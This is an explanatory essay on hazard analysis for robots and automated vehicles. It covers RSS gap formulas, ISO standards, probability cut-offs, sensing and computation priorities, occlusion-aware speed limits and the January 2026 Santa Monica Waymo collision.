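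Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017, turns such assumptions into distances. A car following another in the same lane must keep a gap of at least

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

Here v is the speed of the following car and u is the speed of the car ahead. The formula assumes that the follower might accelerate at rate a during its response time ρ before braking at b or more, while the car ahead brakes at no more than B. If both cars are travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 m/s², the gap must be at least 25.7 metres.

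If the car ahead hits a stationary lorry and stops dead, it has slowed far more sharply than 8 m/s². A follower that does no more than the formula requires will hit it at about 38 km/h. Guarding against this would take a gap of 39.8 metres, which other drivers would keep filling. Choosing B therefore also means choosing which crashes the car can avoid. RSS might assign no blame to the follower, but its passengers could still be hurt, so the car also needs a way to respond to events outside the assumptions. Engineers should log how often other road users break each assumption, and revise any that turn out to be wrong.

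### Foreseeable misuse of robots

The current standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which has two parts, both revised in February 2025. It applies only to workplaces that exclude the public and admit only working adults (ISO, 2025). Part 1 covers hazards in intended use and under specified kinds of misuse that the manufacturer can reasonably foresee (ISO, 2025). Part 2 uses the same wording for the integrator, the company that installs the robot (ISO, 2025).

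ISO 13482 covers robots that help people in daily life. Its 2014 edition applies to personal care robots used as intended or under reasonably foreseeable conditions (ISO, 2014). In June 2026, ISO listed a second edition as a final draft in the approval phase. The testing company Intertek already refers to an "EN ISO 13482:2026", so the new edition may be out. ISO's 2024 draft extends the standard to professional service robots but leaves robot vacuum cleaners and lawnmowers to other standards. Under that draft, engineers set the required performance of safety controls based on severity, probability of occurrence and the possibility of avoidance, so a rarer hazard probably still gets a less demanding requirement than a more common one that is equally severe and avoidable.

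Under ISO's (2019) guidelines for applying the 2014 edition, manufacturers identify foreseeable misuse during the risk assessment and change the design to make it less likely. Any misuse they cannot eliminate helps define the robot's limits of use. This is reasonable for trained operators, who can learn those limits, but a toddler may climb on a robot without knowing them. A household robot should therefore keep watching for misuse that its manual forbids.

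Assuming misuse can raise a hazard's rating considerably. In the NHTSA study, analysts rated the sudden loss of lane centring B when an attentive driver supervised the system. They raised the rating to D when they assumed that the driver had stopped paying attention, which owners' manuals warn against.

### A default for everything else

However long the list is, the robot will eventually meet something that is not on it. Its default response should depend on things it can measure without recognising the object, such as size, distance, speed and whether the object is moving into its path. If an unfamiliar object might be solid or alive, the robot can slow down, keep its distance and take a closer look. This default should apply whenever no specific rule does, and it would have covered the pedestrian in Salem and colleagues' example.

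Stopping isn't always safe, even though it is the obvious default. A robot that stops on a staircase or in a traffic lane creates a new hazard, and one that stops for every unfamiliar object will make little progress. The 2019 guidelines say that a personal care robot can also reach a safe state without a protective stop, by adjusting its speed to the distance and relative speed of obstacles. A team should also specify when the robot must ask a person for help and what it does if nobody answers.

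### Where to stop listing

If a team counts every imaginable catastrophe, the invented ones will dominate its calculations. Suppose someone suggests that driving past a certain van might start a chain of events that kills a billion people. Using the costs from the first section, and assuming losses add up, the car should brake even if the probability is one in a trillion, and nobody can prove that it is lower. A planner that focuses on the worst outcomes, as with conditional value at risk (CVaR), has the same problem because the invented disaster is one of them. One answer is that braking might be just as likely to cause the catastrophe. Before counting a hazard, a team can reasonably require a plausible explanation of how the harm would occur and how the robot's response would reduce it.

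The simplest cut-off is a probability floor, below which the team ignores a hazard. ISO 26262 effectively has one, since its rating table has no row for E0, the class for "incredible" situations. The best argument for a floor is that nobody can tell by judgment whether a probability is one in a billion or one in a trillion, so decisions that depend on the difference are arbitrary.

The main objection to ignoring hazards below a probability floor is that their probabilities add up. Suppose twenty things could come out from behind a van, including a child, a cyclist and a person in a wheelchair, each with a probability of 1 in 100,000 and each as bad to hit as the child. Each is well below the 1 in 10,001 threshold for braking, but together they have a probability of about 1 in 5,000, twice the threshold. A team that uses a floor should add together the hazards that call for the same response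 before applying it.

Another approach is to make risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which in British safety law means reducing it until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) recommends using ALARP to decide when to stop searching for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, because finding all of them is practically impossible. The advantage of ALARP is that a rare hazard still gets attention when the remedy is cheap. A software change that costs $1 per car and prevents one death per million cars costs $1 million per life saved. An extra sensor that costs $100 per car and has the same benefit would cost $100 million per life saved.

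Those calculations need an estimate of how many deaths each measure would prevent, which is hardest to make for rare hazards. The same review warns that exposure figures taken from human driving may not apply to automated vehicles, which drive differently. The company that would pay for the measure often also makes the estimate, and it has a reason to find the cost disproportionate.

A team can instead compare the robot with a competent human. Salem and colleagues cite a German ethics commission's "positive risk balance", the principle that automated driving should be less risky than human driving. This comparison can use accident records, which include harm from hazards that nobody thought to list and exclude invented catastrophes. But people are a weak benchmark for rare hazards because they often miss them, and a robot could beat the human average while failing at something that any person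 would handle.

The records can also contain too little data to support the comparison. Salem and colleagues imagine a fleet of 1,000 automated vans in Berlin that kills one pedestrian at a crosswalk per year, or one per 8 million operating hours. They calculate the rate for human drivers from a single such death recorded from 2006 to 2011, an average speed of 24 km/h and total traffic of 8.623 million km a year. This gives one death per 2.2 million hours, which makes the vans look almost four times as safe. However, 8.623 million km is only about 2 km a year for each Berliner, so the true figure is probably 8.6 billion, which would make the vans about 270 times as dangerous as human drivers. Even with the right traffic figure, one death is compatible with a true rate forty times lower or five times higher.

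A team can combine the three approaches. Comparison with humans is most useful for setting a ceiling on total harm, where the data are best. Below that ceiling, the team can use ALARP to decide which individual measures are worth taking, and a floor to exclude hazards that would not change the robot's behaviour even when added together.

### A hazard entry that a tester can check

An instruction to "take care near parked vehicles" is almost impossible to fail. The entry below, with invented numbers, is specific enough to test.

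| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Operating conditions | Driverless car on a dry city street in daylight, with stopped vehicles 1.5 m to the side of its path |
| Hazard | A child runs into the car's path from behind a stopped vehicle |
| Rating | S3, E4, C3, so level D for faults in detection or braking |
| Where to look | Every gap a child could come through, whether or not anyone is visible |
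| Assumed behaviour | The child runs at up to 3 m/s and emerges at least 6 m ahead of the car |
| Response in advance | Pass at 25 km/h or less |
| Response to the child | Brake at 7 m/s² within 0.3 seconds of the child emerging, and stop without contact |
| Outside the assumptions | Brake in the same way, record any impact speed and review the entry |
| Limit on false alarms | At most one hard stop per 1,000 passes in which nobody emerges |
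| Test | Release a child-sized dummy 6, 8 and 12 m ahead at 1, 2 and 3 m/s, mixed with passes in which no dummy appears |

At 25 km/h, the car travels 2.1 metres in 0.3 seconds and another 3.4 metres while braking, so it stops within the 6 metres. At 30 km/h it would need 7.5 metres and fail the test. Because false alarms are limited, a team cannot pass the test by making the car brake at every gap.

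The weakest part of the entry is the assumption that the child emerges at least 6 metres ahead. If a child appeared 4 metres ahead, the car would hit them at about 17 km/h. If the team finds that unacceptable, it can lower the passing speed to 20 km/h, at which the car stops in 3.9 metres.

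## Dividing sensing and computation among possible hazards

The entry above requires the car to check every gap a child could come through. On a street with twenty parked vehicles and a bus pulling out, the car's software needs a rule for where to look and what to process first.

### Why a sensible planner neglects rare events

Economists have studied a similar problem in people. Máckowiak and Wiederholt (2011), in *Inattention to Rare Events*, modelled someone who must prepare for both normal times and a rare event but can process only K bits of information. In simplified notation, the person chooses k, the number of bits to spend on the rare event, to minimise

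pL × 2^(−2k) + qN × 2^(−2(K − k))

Here p is the probability of the rare event and q is the probability of normal times. L and N are the losses the person would expect in each without preparation. Each bit allocated to a situation cuts the remaining loss there to a quarter of its previous value.

The best split gives the person the same probability-weighted loss in normal times and in the rare event. If the rare event is a thousandth as likely as normal times, the loss that remains when it happens is a thousand times as large. A more severe event gets more attention, but that ratio doesn't change. At this likelihood, with six bits to divide and equal losses, the rare event gets about 0.5 bits. If its loss is 10,000 times as large, it gets 3.8 bits. With six bits and equal losses, an event gets no attention once it is less than 1/4,096 as likely as normal times.

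This neglect is efficient if the person bears the whole loss and knows the true probabilities. Preparing more for the rare event would then do more harm in normal times than it prevented. A designer should override the split when either condition fails.

The first condition fails when somebody else bears part of the loss. Maćkowiak and Wiederholt show that limited liability, a cap on what the decision-maker can lose, usually reduces attention to rare events further. People make bigger mistakes in situations they have barely thought about, so their losses there reach the cap more often, and the cap removes more of the incentive to prepare. They apply this to the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, where workers found nothing in the emergency manual about venting a reactor without electricity. A robot's maker may likewise be liable for less than the full harm a death does to the victim and their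 family, so the software should count all of that harm as its loss.

The second condition fails when the estimated probability drifts. In one of the model's examples, an event has a true probability of 1% per period, and people start with the right estimate. After 100 periods without the event, their estimate has halved and they prepare even less. When the event finally occurs, the estimate doubles. A robot that learned hazard rates only from its own trips would become less prepared in the same way, so designers should pool data across a fleet and limit how far trips without a hazard can lower an estimate.

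The model concerns plans made in advance, whereas a robot can look again as a scene changes. The robot can still use the model's idea of comparing how much harm the next unit of attention would prevent in each place.

### A score for the next look

A robot can estimate that harm by multiplying together the probability of the hazard, the loss if it causes harm, how much looking raises the chance of detecting it, and the chance that detection prevents the harm. In the example below, a loss of 1 is the loss from one needless hard stop.

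| Where to look | Probability | Loss | Detection gained | Chance of averting harm | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap beside a parked van | 0.002 | 10,000 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| Visible car ahead | 0.05 | 100 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.35 |

The robot should look at the gap first, even though trouble from the car is 25 times as likely. A probability of 0.002 would be far too high for an ordinary street but might be reasonable for a van outside a school at drop-off time. It is about twenty times the braking threshold from the first section, so the robot should already be slowing down while it looks.

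The order reverses if the first factor falls below about 0.00056, so an error of a factor of three and a half is enough to change it. If the software used the 1 in 100,000 from the earlier examples, the gap would score 0.024 and the visible car would score 56 times as much. Engineers can measure the detection gained by testing with a dummy, but they may easily misjudge the probability of a rare hazard by a factor of ten. As a precaution, the software can use the top of the plausible range when choosing where to look, because an extra look uses few resources, and use the best estimate for braking decisions.

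Three refinements make the score more useful:

- **Time.** If the gap takes 40 milliseconds to examine and the car takes 10, the robot should compare scores per millisecond. The car then wins narrowly, by 0.135 to 0.12.
- **Repeated looks.** A second look at the gap usually adds less than the first. If it would raise the chance of detection by only 0.05, its score falls to 0.8 and the car is next.
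- **False alarms.** The score counts only the harm that detection prevents. A look can also show that a gap is empty and spare the passengers a needless stop, which a fuller calculation would include.

If the van hides the gap completely, the robot gains nothing by looking from the same place, so it has to move or allow for someone it cannot see.

### Aiming the sensors

A lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, and most automotive lidars have the same range in every direction. Hogendoorn, Wosten and colleagues (2025), in *Misdetection Risk-aware Adaptive LiDAR Sensing for Automotive Driving*, simulated one that divides its surroundings into eight sectors and sends more laser power into those where a missed detection would cost most. The extra power lets it detect targets farther away. Their software divides the area around the car into half-metre cells and gives each a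 risk:

risk = speed factor × (map risk + risk from known objects + risk from time since the last scan)

The mapped risk is higher where pedestrians may walk. The software multiplies each cell's risk by the chance of missing a target there, adds up the results and finds the power settings that minimise the total. It must keep to a fixed average power and, to protect people's eyes, use no more than 12 watts per sector.

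The researchers tested the method on 280 snapshots from seven scenes in nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings. Compared with giving every sector equal power, it reduced the total by a median of about 42% at an average of 6 watts and about 50% at 9 watts. At 12 watts every sector is already at the cap, so the method can't improve on equal power. The total is the quantity the software minimises, so these reductions don't establish that a real car would find more pedestrians or hit fewer.

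The result also depends on debatable weights. Hogendoorn and colleagues set the cost of hitting a vehicle at 0.552 of the cost of hitting a pedestrian, citing average payouts from law firms' web pages. The speed factor, as printed, falls to 0.2 for a cell three seconds away but is 0.5 for every cell beyond that, so a distant cell can count for more than a nearer one.

The map is based on the assumption that pedestrians stay out of vehicle-only lanes, so it can direct power away from a pedestrian in one of those lanes, where detection matters most. The Uber test car's software similarly had no provision for jaywalkers. The time term helps by raising a cell's uncertainty by an eighth of its maximum after each half-second scan that returns nothing from that cell. But the uncertainty takes four seconds to peak, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 56 metres, and the method sets no minimum power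 for any sector.

Other robots can choose where to put the camera. *Beyond Uncertainty* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) simulated a ground robot delivering an object along a fixed path while a flying robot took pictures to improve its map. Ordinary methods choose the view that would give the most information about the whole scene. The paper's method considers only the space inside a set of spheres centred on points along the path, and enlarges a sphere where a collision looks more likely. It measures danger by the average distance to an obstacle in the worst 10% of cases, a form of CVaR.

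Across ten indoor scenes, the masking reduced the error in the estimated distance to the nearest obstacle by 24% with one method of choosing views and 18% with another. Much of the benefit may come simply from concentrating on the path. In a separate comparison, the error was 0.392 with spheres of a fixed radius of 0.5 and 0.370 with spheres whose radius varied with risk.

The masking can also make a mistaken judgment of safety permanent. With the published settings, a point on the path whose worst-case distance is 1 metre gets a sphere of radius 7 centimetres. Every mapped obstacle is at least a metre away, so the sphere contains none of them and that point no longer influences the choice of view. If the map is missing a glass table there, nothing prompts the flying robot to look for it. Liu and colleagues partly guard against this by choosing the first five extra views without the mask.

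### Processing urgent regions first

Even when a camera captures a child clearly, the computer may process that part of the image too late. Computer scientists call it priority inversion when less urgent work runs before, or together with, more urgent work. In *Taming Algorithmic Priority Inversion in Mission-Critical Perception Pipelines*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) point out that standard vision software does this constantly, because it gives the sky as much processing as the car in front and handles images in order of arrival.

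Their alternative uses lidar to locate objects, crops the camera image around each one and sets each crop's deadline to the time left before the robot would collide with the object. The neural network runs in stages and can give a rough answer after the first stage and improve it later, so the computer can switch to a more urgent crop between stages. The software also discards older crops of the same object.

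On a small computer designed for vehicles, processing a full image took 350 milliseconds, while processing all the crops from one image took 83 milliseconds. The hazard entry allowed 300 milliseconds from the child's appearance to braking, so processing the full image on that computer would have taken too long. With the new scheduling, almost no object missed its deadline. Processing in order of arrival did much worse, especially for objects less than a second from collision.

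The hardware can also cause inversion. According to *MESC* (2024), an urgent task on an AI chip that cannot interrupt its current job may wait several hundred million clock cycles, or several tenths of a second at a billion cycles per second. Allowing the chip to switch tasks after any instruction nearly eliminates the wait.

Cropping makes the camera depend on whatever chooses the crops. If the lidar chooses them and misses a child, the camera software never examines that part of the image, even if the child is plainly visible in it. A gap beside a van gets no deadline based on time to collision, because there is no object in it yet. Deadlines also ignore severity, so a plastic bag and a toddler at the same distance are treated as equally urgent. *Enhancing Predictability of Multi-Tenant DNN Inference for Autonomous Vehicles' Perception* (2026) describes a scheduler that sends an image to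 every perception task if a detector flags it as safety-critical, for example because a pedestrian is crossing. That helps with severity, but only in situations the detector recognises.

Periodic full scans reduce this dependence. Sakib, Hu and Abdelzaher (2025), in *CSRAP*, process a whole image at intervals, such as every tenth one. In between, their software estimates how known objects have moved, shrinks the crops and packs several into one small image. It chooses which objects to include by tracking

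uncertainty = importance × growth rate × time since last inspection ÷ accuracy at the reduced size

and tries to keep the highest value on the list as low as possible. A neglected object therefore becomes more urgent with time. On Waymo driving recordings, this found more objects than five other scheduling methods.

An object that has just appeared is not on the list. At ten images per second, a child who emerges just after a full scan may therefore go unexamined for almost a second, unless they are inside another object's crop. A car travelling at 25 km/h covers 6.9 metres in that time, more than the 6 metres assumed in the hazard entry. Processing the full image then took another 0.42 seconds on the small computer in the experiment.

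Scheduling also cannot make up for a weak detector. When Sakib and colleagues ran their detector on every full image, ignoring processing time, it still missed 13% of the most important objects in normal traffic and 18% in busy traffic.

### Deciding which errors matter

Only some perception mistakes call for an emergency manoeuvre. Failing to see a parked car usually makes no difference if it is in a side street, but could be fatal if it is across the planned path. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (Antonante, Veer and colleagues, 2023) presents a monitor designed to tell these cases apart.

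The monitor starts when a separate program reports a possible failure, such as radar detecting an obstacle that the camera missed. It constructs alternative scenes in which the obstacle exists, then simulates how the car's current plan might turn out in the perceived scene and in the alternatives. It sets a threshold at the danger level that only the worst 1% of outcomes in the perceived scene exceed. The monitor raises an alarm if the alternatives would probably exceed this threshold when the perceived scene does not.

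The test used 100 simulated scenarios with perception failures, 24 of which led to a collision. The monitor caught 22 of the 24, with an average of 4.7 seconds' warning, and raised five false alarms. A more cautious method, which assumed that the other vehicles might try to collide, caught 23 but raised false alarms in about 71 of the 76 harmless scenarios.

Those results would look worse if dangerous failures were realistically rare. If only one perception failure in 1,000 led to a collision, about 1 alarm in 70 would be real at the same error rates. The researchers also made the test easier by adding only small errors to the true scene to create the alternatives. In practice, the monitor cannot assess a failure that the first program never reports. A failure that is harmless under the current plan may also become dangerous when the car changes lanes, so the monitor should reassess every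 unresolved failure whenever the plan changes.

### Fast checks and slow ones

Some hazards take more reasoning to recognise than a robot can do for every image. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) proposes a fast check that triggers a slower one. Before deployment, an AI model converts the robot's past observations into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are close together for similar scenes. During operation, the software compares each new observation with the stored ones and gives it an anomaly score within a single time step. Only unusual observations go to a language model, which assesses the consequences and determines whether the robot should intervene.

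The robot needs something safe to do while it waits for a slow hazard check. In *Embodied Hazard Mitigation using Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025), a small robot's hazard check took 6 to 51 seconds across 88 trials, with an average of 20. At the longer delays, the result typically arrived after the robot had acted. A robot moving at half a metre per second travels 10 metres in 20 seconds, so it should slow down or keep its distance as soon as the fast check raises an alarm. Newer models and better hardware will shorten the wait, but the planner must still allow for the longest delay that might occur.

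The slow model receives only the scenes that the fast check flags as unfamiliar, so a common sight such as a van parked by the kerb is unlikely to reach it. Designers can add known precursors of hazards to the slow model's triggers, however ordinary they look. They can also send it a random sample of scenes that passed the fast check, to find out what the check misses.

### Sensors beyond the robot

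A building's cameras and sensors can watch places the robot has not reached. Ingle and Kim (2026), in *Seeing Danger Before Moving*, tested this with a small rover and three corridors containing hazards such as heat, water and unstable ground. The fixed sensors detected the hazards, and the rover used its own sensors only to find its position and move. Warnings came an average of 4.2 seconds before the rover would have reached a hazard. Time in hazardous areas fell from 42.5 seconds with no hazard information to 12.8 seconds, and the share of successful missions rose from 82% to 95%.

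The software combines each new reading with its earlier estimate instead of relying on the reading alone. This reduced the false-positive rate from 0.21 to 0.05 but increased the delay in detecting a hazard from 0.3 to 1.1 seconds. The longer delay is acceptable for a spreading puddle but far too long for a running child, and Ingle and Kim say their system does not model fast-moving people.

Its system keeps updating the estimated probability that a place is dangerous even when no sensor can currently see it. Each update changes the probability from b to 0.95b + 0.05(1 − b), which gradually moves it toward 50%. At ten updates per second, a place that was judged certainly safe passes the warning threshold of one third after 1.1 seconds, so a judgment of safety expires unless the sensors renew it. Unfortunately, a judgment of danger also expires, and a place that was judged certainly on fire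 drops below the "unsafe" threshold of 0.7 in 0.9 seconds. With separate rates, judgments of safety could still expire quickly while judgments of danger lasted longer.

A robot that relies only on fixed sensors can also miss a hazard when a camera fails or a message arrives late. Robots should ignore old messages and keep checking the area immediately around them with their own sensors.

### A minimum scan everywhere

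Each of these methods can stop checking a place because an earlier judgment, a map or another program marked it as unimportant. Designers can reduce this risk by guaranteeing every region some checks, whatever its priority score. The software first reserves enough sensing and computing for these checks, then allocates the rest by score.

How often a region needs checking depends on how soon the robot would have to react to something there. Suppose a hazard appears in the car's path at distance d just after a scan. The next scan and its processing must finish within

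t = (d − v² / 2b) / v

where v is the car's speed and b is its braking rate. The table gives the longest acceptable time with the 7 m/s² braking assumed in the hazard entry.

| Speed | Hazard 6 m ahead | 12 m ahead | 30 m ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 km/h | 1.1 s | 2.6 s | 6.9 s |
| 25 km/h | 0.37 s | 1.2 s | 3.8 s |
| 40 km/h | Cannot stop in time | 0.29 s | 1.9 s |

The minimum can therefore be much lower for distant regions. Slowing from 25 to 15 km/h triples the time available at 6 metres, so a car that cannot complete its minimum scan in time should slow down until it can.

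Some sensors cannot cover everything on a fixed schedule. A light curtain, for instance, detects objects only where they cross a thin vertical surface that the robot chooses. *Active Safety Envelopes using Light Curtains with Probabilistic Guarantees* (2021) places some of these surfaces at random and calculates the probability that they will hit an object of a given kind. If each random scan had a 20% chance of finding an object, and the scans were independent, ten scans would find it 89% of the time and twenty would find it 99% of the time. The guarantee covers only objects like those in the calculation. Scans may also not be independent, because a detector that fails to recognise something once may fail every time, so repeated scans can miss an object more often than these figures suggest.

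The minimum scan also gives the robot data to correct the probabilities in the priority score. A robot that looks only where it expects hazards will never discover that it was wrong about other places. If it scans a low-priority region one time in fifty and finds a hazard, it can count that hazard fifty times when estimating how common such hazards are, as in importance sampling. For very rare hazards, one robot would need years to learn much this way, so the data are most useful when shared across a fleet.

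## Anticipating road hazards that are not yet visible

A car can scan every gap on schedule and still not see a child standing behind a van. Until the child emerges, the car has only indirect evidence, such as the van, a school nearby or another driver braking for no visible reason. It can use that evidence to slow down or move over in advance, much as the hazard perception training described earlier teaches people to do.

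### Assuming that someone is there

The most cautious method treats every hidden space as occupied. Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer (2018), in *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification*, describe a version for automated cars:

1. The car compares its field of view with a map and marks the edges from which a hidden road user could enter its path.
2. It places an imaginary road user at each of these edges, assuming only that their position, direction and speed lie within stated bounds. Their top speed might be 110% of the speed limit, for example.
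3. It calculates every place the imaginary road user could reach in the next few seconds.
4. It continues along its intended path only if, at the next planning step, it will still have an emergency manoeuvre that avoids all of those places. Otherwise, it carries out the emergency manoeuvre that it checked in the previous step.

The car therefore always has a safe way out if the bounds are right, the map is accurate and the software correctly identifies which areas are hidden.

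When the hidden road user is a pedestrian between parked cars, the emergency manoeuvre is usually to brake, and the method amounts to a speed limit. Graubohm, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments*, derive it from the distance the car needs to stop. If the gap is s metres ahead, the car takes t seconds to start braking and then slows at rate b, its speed v must satisfy

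vt + v²/2b < s

which rearranges to

v < √(t²b² + 2bs) − tb

A car that starts braking after 0.5 seconds and slows at 6 m/s² can stop before a gap 15 metres ahead if it is travelling at no more than about 10.7 m/s (39 km/h). At that speed, it would travel 5.4 metres before braking and 9.6 metres while braking.

The limit falls as the car approaches, to 22 km/h at 6 metres and 6 km/h at 1 metre. To keep the car from stopping at every gap, Graubohm and colleagues drop the limit once the car is so close that a pedestrian could no longer get in front of it. Suppose a hidden person needs T seconds to reach the car's path. At a steady speed v, the person can get in front only if the car is at least vT metres away. The car can stop within that distance if

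v ≤ 2b(T − t)

The table gives the resulting speeds for the same delay and braking rate. These speeds do not account for the car's better view into the gap as it approaches.

| Assumed speed of the hidden person | Hidden area 1.5 m from the car's path | Hidden area 3 m from the car's path |
|---|---|---|
| 0.84 m/s (slow walk) | 56 km/h | 133 km/h |
| 1.6 m/s (brisk walk) | 19 km/h | 59 km/h |
| 3 m/s (running child) | No speed is low enough | 22 km/h |

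Under the hazard entry in the section on specification, a car could pass at 25 km/h with a running child 1.5 metres away, on the assumption that the child would emerge at least 6 metres ahead. Even with that entry's quicker reaction and harder braking, a child who emerged between about 3.5 and 5.5 metres ahead could get in front of the car before it stopped. The car would have to pass at 10 km/h to remove that danger.

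### Streets lined with parked cars

If parked cars line the whole street, the limit applies almost all the time. A car takes 95 seconds to cover 500 metres at 19 km/h, compared with 36 seconds at 50 km/h.

Graubohm and colleagues simulated a harder case, in which oncoming traffic forced an automated vehicle to pass just 0.325 metres from three parked campers. They assumed that pedestrians walk at 1.6 m/s and that the vehicle takes a second to react and brakes at 6.5 m/s². Its average speed fell from 8.33 to 4.82 m/s, and the trip took 29.1 seconds instead of 16.8. At each camper it slowed to below walking pace, with braking that the researchers describe as extremely uncomfortable. When they assumed a slow reaction, black ice and pedestrians who sprint, the trip took 76 seconds.

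Even the milder limit did not rule out a collision, because a child might run faster than 1.6 m/s, ride a bicycle out of the gap or jump out of one of the parked vehicles. Graubohm and colleagues see a similar conflict in Mobileye's RSS framework. Its documents describe slowing down for a person who might emerge from any hidden space as "too defensive", but its test for whether the car is to blame may require the car to drive slower than 10 km/h near such spaces.

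The speed of hidden people is the easiest assumption to relax, but small changes to it have large effects. In a parking-garage experiment in *Safe, Deterministic Trajectory Planning for Unstructured and Partially Occluded Environments* (2021), raising the assumed top speed of pedestrians from 0.5 to 2 m/s changed one route's rating from "safe" to "hazardous" at one setting. European crash-avoidance tests use a child dummy moving at 5 km/h, although Graubohm and colleagues note that even young children can run twice as fast. With the delay and braking rate used in the table, a vehicle designed for the test could pass a gap 1.5 metres away at 25 km/h, but one designed for a child running at 10 km/h would have to pass at less than 2 km/h.

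Moving over is often better than slowing down. If a pedestrian might walk out of a hidden area at 1.6 m/s, doubling the car's distance from that area from 1.5 to 3 metres roughly triples the car's permitted speed. Sensors at the car's front corners also help because they can see past a parked vehicle sooner than a sensor on the roof or windscreen. A roof sensor may see over a low bonnet, but not over a camper.

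On narrow streets, where neither measure is enough, someone has to decide which collisions a car need not be able to avoid. Graubohm and colleagues argue that developers should not decide this alone and call for a public debate. They also suggest changing streets so that people cannot step out from hidden places right next to traffic.

### How likely is a hidden child?

A planner can relax the rule further by estimating how likely it is that someone is behind each vehicle. Suppose a car would slow from 40 to 20 km/h over the last 15 metres before a gap, which takes an extra 1.35 seconds. The earlier examples counted a needless hard stop as a harm of 1 and hitting a child as a harm of 10,000. If ten seconds of delay are as bad as one needless stop, the delay from slowing down is a harm of 0.135. Slowing down is then worthwhile when its chance of preventing a collision with a child exceeds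 about 1 in 74,000.

Outside a school at drop-off time, where the earlier example used a probability of 0.002, the benefit of slowing down would be about 150 times the disadvantage. On an ordinary street, where the probability is 1 in 100,000, the car would not slow down. But a fleet that passed a million such gaps a day would hit about ten children a day. That would be intolerable, so either the true probability must be far lower or the penalty assigned to hitting a child is too low. Developers need to check the fleet's total expected harm as well as the individual decision.

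Estimating the probability requires data on how often people emerge from hidden places, which few developers have for every kind of street. The planner can still narrow down where somebody could be by storing earlier sensor data. If the sensors detected nobody on a pavement a second ago and people move at no more than 3 m/s, anyone on it now must have been within 3 metres of it then.

Designers also have to decide where to place hypothetical pedestrians. *Occlusion-aware Risk Assessment and Driving Strategy for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) assumes that hidden vehicles stay in their lanes but that hidden pedestrians could be anywhere, which accounts for jaywalkers.

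In one simulation in *Overcoming the Fear of the Dark* (2023), a pedestrian walked out from between two parked cars at 0.84 m/s. A planner that tracked hidden areas had already cut its speed by 65% when it detected the pedestrian 6.5 metres away. Without that tracking, the planner swerved and missed the pedestrian by 0.3 metres. The planner's assumed top walking speed was also 0.84 m/s, so the test does not show how it would respond to a running child.

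A low risk score can simply mean that a planner drives slowly. *Learning A Unified Risk Map for Autonomous Driving in Partially Observable Environments* (2026) trains a model to predict how risky each unseen area is. A rival planner got a lower risk score, but the researchers think this may be because it drove more slowly and the score heavily penalises speed in risky areas. They also found that recorded drives alone were not enough to train the model, because each recording shows only one of the possible outcomes and critical cases are missing.

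Orzechowski and colleagues object that a car using probabilities will keep to its plan until it notices a significant risk, by which time a collision may be unavoidable. Their method avoids this only for people whose movements stay within the bounds it assumes, and the parked-car examples show how slowly a car must drive if those bounds include running children. A reasonable compromise is to apply the strict speed limit everywhere, assuming a modest walking speed for pedestrians, and to raise that assumed walking speed where children are more likely.

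### The Santa Monica collision

A slightly lower approach speed might have prevented the January 2026 collision in Santa Monica, where a child crossed from between queuing cars into the path of a Waymo car. According to the NTSB's preliminary findings, the collision happened at about 8:30 a.m. in clear, dry weather, just after the car had dropped off a passenger at a school. The car was travelling at 17 mph in a 25-mph school zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15-mph zone. NHTSA also noted a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby.

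The NTSB's account, which relies on video from the car and a school surveillance camera, confirms that the car braked but gives no impact speed or probable cause. The impact speed of under 6 mph is Waymo's figure, and the 14 mph for an attentive human driver is a model's prediction.

Waymo did not name the model. Elsewhere it has used one called NIEON, which represents an unimpaired driver who is looking at the danger. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues explain in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* that NIEON starts from the automated car's speed before the conflict. If Waymo used NIEON here, the simulated human also approached at 17 mph, with no chance to slow down beforehand. In June, Waymo (2026) announced a newer model that can also represent drivers who anticipate risk.

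The speeds Waymo gave for its car allow a rough calculation of how much slower it would have needed to go. Braking at 6 m/s², a car needs 0.6 metres to stop from 6 mph, so this one would have needed less than another metre. Had it approached at about 16 mph and braked in the same way, it would have stopped before the point of impact. Other plausible delays and braking rates give almost the same answer. However, a slower car would have arrived later, when the child would have been in a different place, so the calculation does not prove that there would have been no contact.

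The right speed is also easy to choose once we know where the child emerged. Without that knowledge, the strict rule might have made the car crawl past the whole queue. The car was near a school at drop-off time with other children nearby, and these would still have been good reasons for a planner that used probabilities to slow it down. According to Waymo's reply to NHTSA, the agency has asked how Waymo's cars identify school zones and groups of children.

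### Learning the signs that precede a hazard

Sometimes another road user's behavior reveals a danger that the car's sensors cannot detect. A driver ahead who brakes for no visible reason may be braking for an animal or a fallen load. Suppose there is a hidden obstacle in 1 of every 10,000 moments, and the driver ahead brakes for no visible reason in 90% of those moments and 1% of the others. When that driver brakes this way, the probability of an obstacle rises from 0.01% to about 0.9%. There is usually still no obstacle, but the car loses very little by easing off the accelerator.

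Early systems relied on hand-written rules, such as "a child might emerge from behind a stopped bus", and engineers had to add a rule for each new situation. In *Predicting Risks Before They Happen*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) instead trained vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, to recognise early signs of hazards.

PotentialRiskQA is a dataset built from 523 driving scenarios, most of them from public videos and existing collections. Experts marked when a precursor to the hazard appeared, when the hazard itself became visible, and when the collision or near-collision occurred. The median time between the precursor and the visible hazard was 1.63 seconds. Noticing the precursor roughly doubled the median warning time before the collision or near-collision, from 1.5 seconds to 2.9.

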